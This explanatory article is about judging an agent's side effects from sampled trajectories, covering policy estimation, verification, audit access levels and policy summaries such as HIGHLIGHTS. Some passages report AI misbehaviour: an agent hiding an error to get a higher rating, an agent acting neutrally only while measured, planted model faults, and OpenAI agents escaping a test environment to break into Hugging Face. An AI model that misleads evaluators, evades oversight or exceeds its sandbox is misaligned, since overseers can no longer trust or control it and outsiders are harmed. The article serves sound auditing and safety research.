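# Communicating a policy through sampled trajectories and checking it for side effects

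## Agents, policies, trajectories and side effects

In reinforcement learning and automated planning, an agent is a program or machine that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to complete a task. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation it may meet. This rule often covers too many situations for a person to read, or is stored in a neural network that nobody can interpret, so an observer who wants to know how the agent will behave is given recordings of it at work, called trajectories. The observer uses them to estimate the policy and judge whether it causes unwanted changes in the world.

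In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) posed the problem with a robot that gives a person a few sample runs instead of its full policy. The person reconstructs the policy from the runs, estimates the damage it does and compares the estimate with a tolerance.

### Policies and the runs they produce

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p₀(s) of starting in each state s, a transition function T and a reward function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function scores each step for its contribution to the task. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per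 state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always enlarge the state to include the whole past, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. Many agents see only part of the state. In a maze, for example, a camera image of a door may match several places, each of which requires a different move. Such an agent needs a policy that maps its history of observations to actions.

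A trajectory τ is the sequence of states and actions in one run: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the final state. The policy and the environment together fix its probability:

P(τ | π) = p₀(s₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The product covers every step t of the run. Murphy also includes a factor for the reward at each step, but an observer of side effects can leave it out. The probabilities of all possible runs make up the trajectory distribution. Since the environment contributes its own factor at every step, the same policy has a different trajectory distribution in a different building. A state that seldom arises will appear in few recordings, whatever the agent would do there.

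### How far apart two policies are

The observer's reconstruction is the estimated policy, π̂. A common measure of its error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions. With finitely many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each outcome's two probabilities.

*Importance Sampling with an Estimated Behavior Policy* gives an example from a grid world. In one state, the policy moves up, right, down or left with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. In a sample of its moves, the proportions are 0.15, 0.35, 0.3 and 0.2, so the data look as if a slightly different policy had produced them. The largest difference is for moving down, which has probability 0.4 but makes up only 0.3 of the sample. The absolute differences add up to 0.2, and the distance is half that sum, 0.1.

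The same measure applies to whole runs. If the trajectory distributions of π and π̂ are within 0.01 of each other, the probability of any event in a run, such as a breakage, differs by at most 0.01 between the two policies. If each run gets a penalty between 0 and M, the average penalties of the two policies differ by at most M times the distance between their trajectory distributions. An observer with such a bound would not need to know in advance which harm to look for.

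### Side effects

A side effect is a change an agent causes in its surroundings that its task does not require and its objective does not mention. The best-known example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalise broken vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such thing. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, since the existing state of a place may reflect what people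 want.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) also uses a box in its main example. A robot must push the box from one place to another as fast as possible. Its model contains everything needed to minimise the time, but not what happens when a box slides over a rug, so the robot crosses the rug and dirties it. According to its model, the robot has made no mistake, and the owner may not object if the alternative is a robot that takes ten times as long. The paper's formal definition gives each pair of trajectory and environment a probability that the side effect occurs. The same trajectory can therefore do harm in one room and not in another, and whether it does harm can depend on chance.

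Side effects depend on the agent's trajectory, and the policy determines the trajectory. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) make this connection in their survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, whose examples include a self-driving car that soaks pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. They also classify side effects by how often they occur and by whether they always or only sometimes occur when the conditions for them are present.

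To compare runs, an observer can give each one a side-effect score, a number that is higher when the side effects are worse. The policy's side-effect score is then the average over its trajectory distribution. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, similarly define a "behavior measure" as any function from a policy to a number. They calculate their measures from the policy's action probabilities alone, without sampling runs or considering consequences. An observer who has only recordings can't do this, and measuring side effects requires looking at consequences.

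### Runs in place of the policy

The 2021 procedure has two parties. The actor is a robot that plans for its task and has no knowledge of side effects. The designer, typically the robot's user, knows what harm matters and can rearrange the room. They share a map. The designer also needs the actor's policy, but in large problems a compact representation of a policy is hard to come by, so the actor supplies a finite set of runs from start to goal. The procedure then goes as follows:

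1. The actor computes its best policy for the current room and samples some runs from it.
2. The designer pairs each state in the runs with the action the actor took there. These pairs are π̂.
3. The designer estimates the side-effect penalty of π̂ in this room and compares it with a tolerance, δ_D.
4. If the penalty exceeds δ_D, the designer picks a change to the room, such as moving the vase, and the actor plans again.

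The designer can measure the robot's damage by counting it in the runs, but needs to reconstruct the policy to choose a change to the room. The designer ranks the candidate changes by the drop in penalty minus the cost of the change, with the policy held fixed, and so must predict what the robot would do to a room that does not exist yet.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tried this in simulation on a 15-by-15 grid, with 24 possible changes and a penalty of 5 for dirtying the rug or knocking over the vase. The designer needed at most five runs to find a change that avoided the side effects. In a driving task with potholes, which Saisubramanian and colleagues reported in 2022, ten runs were enough if the designer tried every change. These numbers are small partly because of the set-up. The actor's policy is deterministic, so seeing the robot in a state once shows what it always does there, and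 a rug on its usual path appears in nearly every run.

The two authors observe that the designer can recover the complete policy if the runs include every state the policy can reach. They do not work out how many runs that takes or how wrong π̂ may be until then, and their proofs assume that the designer knows π exactly. The 2022 paper assumes that the designer can predict the policy from trajectories, but acknowledges that in practice this takes some insight into how the agent behaves.

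### A courier robot

Side effects can occur on routes an agent rarely takes. In an invented example, a courier robot carries parcels through an office building. Its model has 100 states and 5 actions, so its policy is a table of 500 probabilities. In 1 run in 200, the robot finds a door shut and takes a different route, which passes a vase. It breaks the vase in half of those runs.

The environment shuts the door with probability 1/200, the policy then picks the other route with probability 1, and the environment makes the vase fall with probability 1/2. By the product formula, the side-effect rate is 1/200 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/400, or 0.25% per run. If a broken vase has a penalty of 1 and everything else has a penalty of 0, the policy's expected side-effect penalty is 0.0025 per run.

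A second robot has the same table except in one row, which tells it to wait at the shut door. In that state the two policies never choose the same action, so the total variation distance between their action distributions is 1, the largest possible value. The distance between their trajectory distributions is only 0.005, because the door is open in 199 runs out of 200 and the robots then do the same thing.

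### The argument from runs to a verdict

Suppose the building manager watches some of the courier robot's runs, sees little or no breakage, and concludes that the robot is acceptable. This argument has four premises.

1. The runs come from the policy that the agent will follow in use. The courier in the recordings has the same software as the courier on duty, and works in the same building.
2. The record shows any harm. If a vase broke during a run, the manager can tell from the recording.
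3. There are enough runs. If the robot broke vases more often than the manager can accept, the sample would very likely show it.
4. The side-effect measure captures what matters. The manager's count includes whatever the people in the building would mind.

The conclusion is that the policy's side-effect cost is probably below a stated limit. It is only probable because the runs are drawn at random, and even a large sample can by bad luck include no run with a shut door. A careful conclusion therefore includes both the limit and the chance of error that the observer accepts.

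The same premises apply whether the manager averages the cost over the recorded runs or first builds π̂ and computes the cost from it. Building π̂ adds a source of error, because any mistake in π̂ carries over into the estimated cost.

The people affected should decide where to set the limit. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed users about two imagined products and analysed 180 valid responses for each. About 77% were willing to tolerate a household robot's side effects, such as spraying water on the wall while cleaning the floor. For a self-driving car, about 88% would accept a bumpy ride over potholes, but only 57% would accept hard braking at stop signs.

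### Research that bears on the question

The four premises draw on separate literatures. Statistical testing deals with the number of runs. Researchers on policy summaries study which examples of behaviour help a person most, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers their methods, such as showing the "critical" states in which the agent's choice matters a lot. A reader of such a summary might copy the actions shown, or might guess the agent's reward and predict its actions from that. In the simulations of *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019), readers reconstructed the policy well only when the summary was designed for the method they used.

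Theory on the accuracy of π̂ comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from demonstrations. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) restates a result of Foster and colleagues that, in the worst case, imitating an expert is essentially equivalent to learning the expert's trajectory distribution. The result uses the Hellinger distance, which is related to total variation. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study a similar problem in *Value Alignment Verification*. They look for a "driver's test" that checks with as few queries as possible whether an agent's behaviour fits a person's values. Unlike the courier's manager, who has to use whatever runs are sampled, their tester can choose the questions.

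Research on side effects first penalized large or irreversible changes, and later began to measure what an agent can still reach or achieve afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends one of these later measures and adds formal guarantees on how often violations occur. Some harms can't be traced to a single action, so *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories* (2023) sorts complete runs into categories such as mild, moderate and severe. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), the robots do little or no harm alone, and a central monitor has to estimate the side effects of their joint policy.

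Side effects also arise when language-model agents work on software. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) concerns agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow and thereby harm teams that are not present. An automatic check that reported downstream errors cut the rate of harmful favours from 43.9% to 25.5%, and to 20.7% when it also identified the code responsible. In an example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an agent fails to install a program and suppresses the error message. The human evaluator sees an empty log, thinks the agent may have stopped immediately, and rates the run too highly.

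## Why a full policy is hard to hand over or inspect

The building manager in the courier example works from recordings. The manager could ask for the robot's policy instead, but it may be too large to write out, nobody may be able to read it, or its owner may refuse to share it.

### Size

The courier robot's policy is small. Its table has 500 probabilities, but only 400 are free because the five in each row add up to 1. A deterministic policy needs only 100 entries, one per row, and fits on a single page. There are 5¹⁰⁰ such policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, too many for anyone to try.

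The table grows quickly as the state includes more variables. Suppose the robot also tracks whether each of 20 doors is open. Each door doubles the number of states, so the table now has 100 × 2²⁰ rows, about 105 million.

It grows faster still when the action depends on the past. Take a robot whose camera gives one of 10 readings at each step, and which then picks one of 5 actions. Before its t-th action it has had t readings and taken t − 1 actions, so the number of possible histories is

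10ᵗ × 5ᵗ⁻¹

There are 10 histories before the first action, 500 before the second, 25,000 before the third and about 2 × 10¹⁶ before the tenth. A complete table needs a row for each. For agents built on language models, a table is out of the question. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, write such an agent's policy as

aₜ = π(hₜ, G, 𝒯)

where aₜ is the next action, hₜ is the history of actions and observations, G is the goal and 𝒯 is the set of tools the agent can use. An observation here may be any web page or file.

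Designers avoid the table by using a neural network, which calculates the action from the input using stored numbers called weights. Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights and the architecture (how the network's parts connect) fully specify its behaviour on every possible input. They are also compact. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a network that plays a version of the arcade game Breakout, and its 20,486 weights determine the move for every board. A single 10-by-10 grid of zeros and ones has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 10³⁰, though most of them never arise in play.

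An owner can usually send the whole policy as a file, and the recipient can run it on any input and see the action. But the recipient cannot tell from the numbers in the file what the agent will do in situations that nobody has tried.

### Proving things about a network

Formal verification is one way to learn about a network without trying every input. A program searches for a proof that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. When the constraints on the network's input and output are linear, the problem is to decide whether any input satisfies them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that this problem is NP-complete for networks made of ReLUs, units that leave a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0.

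Checking a proposed input is easy, because one can run the network on it. Finding one can be hard, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has to set a number of variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, and each clause requires at least one of three conditions. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can handle a clause with conditions q₁, q₂ and q₃:

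y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The result is 1 if at least one condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier checks whether the total can reach n. If it can, the puzzle has a solution. A method that verified every such network quickly could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in the class NP, quickly.

This result means that no method can verify all networks in polynomial time unless P = NP. It does not show that the time must grow exponentially, or that any particular network is hard to verify. A simple method treats each ReLU as either on or off, which gives up to 2ⁿ cases for n units. Katz and colleagues' program splits a unit into two cases only when it has to, and they found that it could ignore many units. With it they proved several properties of prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance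 system, each with 300 ReLUs. For example, they proved that the network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

Side effects are hard to express in this form. The constraints cover one input and one output, but a broken vase results from many steps and the environment's response to them. Katz and colleagues proved what the network advises, but not that aircraft following this advice avoid collisions.

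Looking several steps ahead is hard even for someone who knows both the policy and the environment. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, prove that finding the worst run of k steps is at least as hard as the well-known graph problem of finding k + 1 points that are all linked to one another. They get around this by training a second program to control the environment as the agent's opponent. That program produces bad runs quickly, but they are not guaranteed to be the worst.

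### Simpler stand-ins

Someone who cannot read a network can try to replace it with a simpler model. The VIPER algorithm, which Saulières and colleagues describe, learns a decision tree that imitates the network's policy. A decision tree is a series of questions about the state that ends in an action, and its safety is easier to verify than a network's.

Any guarantee about the tree applies only to the tree. If the network still controls the robot, the guarantee may not hold where the network's actions differ from the tree's. The owner could use the tree to control the robot instead, and then the guarantee would hold, but the robot might be worse at its task.

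The disagreements may well be in rare situations, since a tree that ignores them is shorter and loses little accuracy. A tree for the courier robot that leaves out the shut door matches the robot in 199 runs out of 200, so it would score 99.5% on a test of average agreement. But it also leaves out the detour past the vase, the only route on which the robot does any damage.

An accurate substitute for a model can also be too long to read. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, had to describe 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare, using only the models' predictions for patients Astra made up. Astra's formulas matched the predictions closely, with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, but the typical formula had 128 terms. A 42-term formula fitted by an analyst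 scored 0.959. Neural networks were the hardest of the four kinds of model to copy, and Astra's formulas for them scored 0.941.

### Reading the weights

There is evidence that some networks are readable. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights of the Breakout network to Astra and to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and asked each to turn them into an ordinary computer program. Neither model could run the network, but both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs were also easy to understand. Two of the network's units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and a second layer moves the paddle there. The network ignores the bricks. An owner could hand over such a program instead of the weights without any loss to an observer.

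However, Astra had written this network earlier, without training, by devising a plan and setting about 4% of the weights. It left the rest at zero, whereas training sets nearly all the weights, mostly to small values. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could work out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked, such as which action did what. It had similar trouble with small language models that contained a planted fault. It picked out the faulty model in 10 of 10 runs when the fault came from the original training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from extra training afterwards, but it never found what triggered the fault or described the resulting behaviour. An observer checking for side effects would learn that something is wrong, but not what the agent will do.

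Some of what looks like reading a network's weights may be calculation. In an earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang hid relationships in small medical networks and asked Astra to find them. With the weights and no tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one run out of three. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when it could obtain the network's predictions but not its weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026), which trains a language model to read the weights of small networks, also identifies carrying out the calculation, rather than access to the weights, as the bottleneck.

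### Trade secrets and surrounding software

Many owners do not share the weights. A company that has spent heavily on a model will usually treat it as a trade secret, and may host it on its own servers so that customers send requests and receive only the answers. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people have used even this limited access to extract training data and copy models. Some companies publish their models, but according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition has made companies more secretive about their data and architectures.

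For an agent built on a language model, the weights are only part of the policy. In the formula from *TraceAegis*, the action also depends on the history, the goal and the tools. The company that deploys the agent writes the agent's standing instructions, connects it to databases and decides which tools it can use. Changing any of these can change the policy, even if the weights stay the same.

Often no single party has everything needed to inspect a policy. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) gives the example of a business that uses another company's model and has the instructions, the logs and the record of tool use, but not the weights or the training data. An outsider may have none of these. Liu and colleagues note that an agent's prompts and reasoning are often confidential, so they designed their anomaly detector to use only the agent's tool calls.

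*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. The last column shows how each applies to the courier robot.

| Access | What the observer gets | Courier robot |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The system's outputs for any inputs the observer chooses | Its move in any situation the manager sets up |
| Grey-box | Some internal information as well | The probability of each move |
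| White-box | All the weights and internal values, and the ability to retrain the system | The complete network |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests | The maker's training records and its own breakage tests |

The courier's manager has less than black-box access, because the manager has only sampled runs and can't choose the situations. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers of the leading AI models can usually choose their own inputs but often get no further access, and they need the developer's consent even for that.

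### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A system has too many possible inputs to try them all, so testers must guess which ones matter and can miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee that a system has no failures. Testers also see only the system as a whole, so they can't tell whether a harmless answer comes from the model or from a filter over it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Even when a query exposes a failure, testers don't learn its cause, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also stresses.

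Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may adapt its answers to the user's politics. Auditors with black-box access can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on the questions they think to ask. Auditors with white-box access can also examine the values the model computes internally. If no classifier could predict the user's politics from these values, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both groups alike. To prevent leaks, auditors could work in secure rooms at the company, or send in programs that run on the model without copying it, as Casper and colleagues suggest. They could also have legal duties of confidentiality, as financial auditors do.

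Some properties belong to an agent's mechanism rather than to any one set of its behaviour. Hubinger (2019), in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, proposes checking whether an agent's way of optimising favours some goals over others. Hubinger argues that penalising side effects in training helps little if the trained agent ends up pursuing a different objective from the one it was trained on, so it would be better to verify the algorithm inside the agent. Ideally, one could separate the objective from the procedure that pursues it and check each separately.

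To test the procedure, one gives it each goal θ in a set. It produces a policy π_θ, which has an expected value V_θ(π_θ) by the standard of that goal. Doing nothing, π₀, has the value V_θ(π₀). The measure is then

standard deviation over θ of [V_θ(π_θ) − V_θ(π₀)]

If the procedure gains 10 units for each of two goals, the result is 0, meaning it is neutral between them. If it gains 19 for one and 1 for the other, the result is 9. An uneven procedure like this might serve goals that are easy to specify at the expense of others that people also care about. Recordings of the agent show what it does for its present goal but give little idea of how well the same procedure would serve a different one.

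One commenter on the proposal doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an agent's objective from its optimisation. Another pointed out that no procedure can produce perpetual-motion machines, so any set of goals that includes building them will make every procedure look biased. A third objection was that a deceptive agent could behave neutrally only while it was being measured. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the algorithm, not its output, but agreed that this deception could still work if the agent cares about more than the immediate step.

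*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more favourable view of queries. It treats black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit and stronger access as necessary only in some cases. Training data and code alone are not enough, because the same data and code can produce models that behave differently. Queries test the model that people will actually use and expose fewer secrets, and auditors can put the same questions to many systems. The paper compares a black-box audit to crash-testing a car, and white-box access to inspecting every part as well. Its claim that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice is too strong if the developer can tamper with the answers or the system behaves differently under test.

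Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors benefit from greater access in three tasks. The first was to estimate how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor's own model was reasonably large, while more access cut it by at most 0.03. This makes sense because the quantity being estimated is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs. A policy's side-effect score is also an average over what the agent does, so more runs may help estimate it more than inspecting the policy's internals would.

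The second task tested whether auditors could detect tampering, in which a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, however many queries they made. They scored about 0.50, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while auditors with full access averaged about 0.69.

In the third task, auditors had to detect lies by language models. Those with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90, while those who could see one layer scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. With full access and the most data, the detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

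Liu and Yang's stroke study also supports using queries. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk factor that worked backwards, and Astra found it in 69 of 72 runs. A conventional program written for the purpose found all 24. But the flaws were large, and Astra's instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. Liu and Yang could check some of the problems Astra reported, and 15% of those were not in the model.

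None of these experiments tests the case that worries Casper and colleagues most, a failure that almost no input sets off. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that, if trapdoor functions exist, flaws can be hidden so well that testers with limited computing power cannot tell unsafe models from safe ones by querying them. Trapdoor functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse without a secret key, and nobody has proved that they exist. The choice of access therefore depends on the kind of flaw an auditor has reason to expect. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests that white-box access might suit models whose abilities have increased sharply, or cases where the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result.

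In practice, AI companies and outside evaluators negotiate the level. In October 2026, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve whole reports. One person familiar with past dealings said the secrets companies want to protect can be the same facts an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

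OpenAI named four outside assessors the following month. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from one of them, Apollo Research, for security or intellectual property reasons, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. Another of the four, the research organisation METR, had said in October that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's.

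An incident in July 2026 showed how little access outside investigators may get. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance and no way to query the main model involved. They had records to study, but Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

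## Random samples and chosen examples of behaviour

An agent usually produces more runs than anyone can watch, so the observer sees only some of them, either drawn at random or chosen because they seem most informative. A random sample lets the observer estimate how often the agent behaves in a given way. Chosen examples can reveal more in less time, but they don't support that estimate.

### How often the vase breaks

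Suppose the courier robot's maker has recordings of 10,000 runs in the building. The robot breaks the vase in 1 run in 400, so about 25 of the recordings show a breakage. If the maker sends the building manager 100 recordings drawn at random, the share with a breakage is an unbiased estimate of the rate, and confidence limits show how far off it may be. But the probability that none of the 100 shows a breakage is (399/400)¹⁰⁰, or about 78%, and the manager would have to watch 400 runs on average to see one.

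Now suppose the maker searches the recordings and sends one clip of the vase falling. The manager learns at once what can go wrong and that it happens on the detour around the shut door. But the clip would look the same if the robot broke the vase in every fourth run. A search through N random runs finds at least one breakage with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the breakage rate. For 10,000 runs this is practically 1 whether p is 1/4 or 1/400, and it is still 63% if p is only 1/10,000. The clip therefore does almost nothing to tell these rates apart.

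People may infer how often a policy does something even from chosen examples. In a pilot study reported in *"Trust me on this"*, Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025) showed people a summary of how a simulated car drives and asked them to find the same car among others. If the summary contained collisions, people tended to match it with scenes of collisions, regardless of the cars' speeds and lane changes.

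The maker can supply the frequency by adding that the search found 25 breakages in 10,000 random runs. The maker can also send 20 runs drawn at random from those in which the door was shut, and say that the door is shut in 1 run in 200. If the vase breaks in 10 of the 20, the manager can multiply 10/20 by 1/200 to get 1/400. This takes 20 recordings instead of thousands, but the manager has to trust the maker's figure for how often the door is shut.

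Choosing clips at random from a long recording also gives more weight to long runs than choosing whole runs at random does. If a run with the detour takes twice as many steps as any other, about 1% of random clips would come from runs with the detour, although only 0.5% of runs include one.

### A sender who wants approval

A maker that wants to sell the robot can leave the breakages out. It could record 100 runs, delete them all if the vase breaks in any of them, and start again. Since 78% of batches of 100 contain no breakage, this would take 1.3 attempts on average. Producing 1,000 runs without a breakage in the same way would take about 12 attempts. Every recording would be genuine, so a check for forgeries would find nothing. But a manager who took the 1,000 runs for a random sample would think the robot safer than it is.

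The manager can prevent this by not letting the maker choose which runs to show. For example, the robot could number its runs, and the manager could request a random set of numbers before anyone has looked at the recordings. Or the maker could announce the number of runs in advance and hand over all of them. If a maker could easily do this but sends hand-picked runs instead, the manager has reason to be suspicious.

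Chosen examples can also omit harm when nobody intends to deceive, because a well-meant rule for picking good examples can exclude every run in which something breaks.

### HIGHLIGHTS

A policy summary is a small set of clips or situations chosen to help people understand a policy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists summaries as one of four ways to explain a policy. The other three are using a policy that people can read, making the model of the environment readable, and providing tools for visual analysis.

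Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, were early to treat summarising an agent's behaviour as a distinct problem. They compare their summaries to the videos that sports scouting agencies make of players, but note that those videos often show only successes, while a summary of an agent should also include its failures.

Their program looks for moments when the agent's choice makes a large difference to its future reward. For a car in a city, missing a turn hardly matters if the next one is as good, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. The program measures this with the agent's Q-values. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

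I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program built a summary of five clips as follows:

1. It ran the agent in a simulation and kept the latest 40 states and actions in memory.
2. It calculated the importance of each new state.
3. If the summary had fewer than five clips, it added one for the new state. If the summary was full, it did so only when the new state was more important than the least important one there, whose clip it then dropped.
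4. It let the simulation continue for 10 more states before saving the clip, so that viewers saw what led up to the important moment and what followed.
5. After choosing a state, it passed over the next 50 states to keep clips from overlapping.
6. It stopped after 50 simulations.

The five most important moments may all be alike, for example if each is a narrow escape from the same danger. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important state can stay in the summary if it differs enough from the others.

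This rule can miss the courier robot's behaviour beside the vase. Suppose the robot earns points for delivering parcels and loses one for each step. At the top of a staircase, four of its five actions keep it on the landing and are worth 80, 79, 78 and 78 points. The fifth sends it down the stairs and is worth 0, so the importance is 80. Beside the vase, brushing past is worth 80 points and the four ways of steering around it are worth 78, 78, 77 and 77, so the importance is only 3.

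HIGHLIGHTS would select clips of staircases, which the robot never falls down, over clips of the vase, which it often breaks. The robot loses no points for breaking the vase, so the breakage adds nothing to the importance. If it lost 50 points, brushing past would be worth only 55, because the vase falls half the time, and the importance would rise to 23. But the objective leaves out side effects, so the program will show one only if it happens near a moment that matters for the task.

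Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that people consider important, and suggest combining the Q-values of several agents. This would not help if all the agents ignored vases. An observer with a side-effect score could use it in the formula instead of the reward, but would have to know in advance which harms to count.

The clips also have to be chosen from recorded simulations. If the courier robot is simulated 50 times, the probability that it meets a shut door at least once is only 22%. There is therefore a 78% chance that the recordings don't include the detour, in which case no selection rule could find it.

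### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pac-Man programs trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. In the first experiment, 40 people watched summaries of two programs at a time, without seeing the scores, and chose which program they would want to play for them. They received 10 cents for each correct choice. Everyone saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, clips from random moments, and the first clips of a game.

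The odds of choosing the better player were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were most misleading when participants compared the weakest player with the strongest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Amir and Amir suspect that the strongest player took more risks early in the game, since participants often described it as reckless.

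Random clips did fairly well in this experiment. HIGHLIGHTS was clearly better only for comparing the middle player with the strongest. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS was better than random clips in all three comparisons. The diversity variant did better than HIGHLIGHTS in the hardest comparison, between the two weaker players, where the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high.

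Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the middle comparison of the first experiment, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary may think it sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out. Participants also justified their choices by citing single events, such as a ghost catching Pac-Man, so Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is.

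These experiments tested whether people could recognise skill at a game, and the Q-values used to select the clips estimated the score in that game. A building manager who wants to know how a robot treats vases has a harder problem, because the robot's Q-values do not take vases into account.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, show people how an agent acts in the few states in which its choice matters most. They define these critical states in two ways. One uses the entropy of the policy's action probabilities:

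H(s) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is high if the policy picks its actions almost at random and zero if it always picks the same one. A state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold. This test would not work for the courier robot, whose policy is deterministic and so has zero entropy in every state. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding their agents for acting randomly as well as for doing the task, so an agent learns to be decisive only where that increases its total reward.

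Their other definition compares the best action's Q-value with the average over all actions, and they found it more reliable. Unlike the HIGHLIGHTS formula, it does not depend only on the worst action, which the agent may never consider. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, use a later version of HIGHLIGHTS that compares the best action with the second-best. The three rules give different results for the courier robot:

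| Moment | Q-values of the five actions | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the top of the stairs | 80, 79, 78, 78, 0 | 80 | 17 | 1 |
| Beside the vase | 80, 78, 78, 77, 77 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Only the last rule puts the vase ahead of the stairs, and it does so because steering around the vase takes longer. The rule would give the same result if there were no vase.

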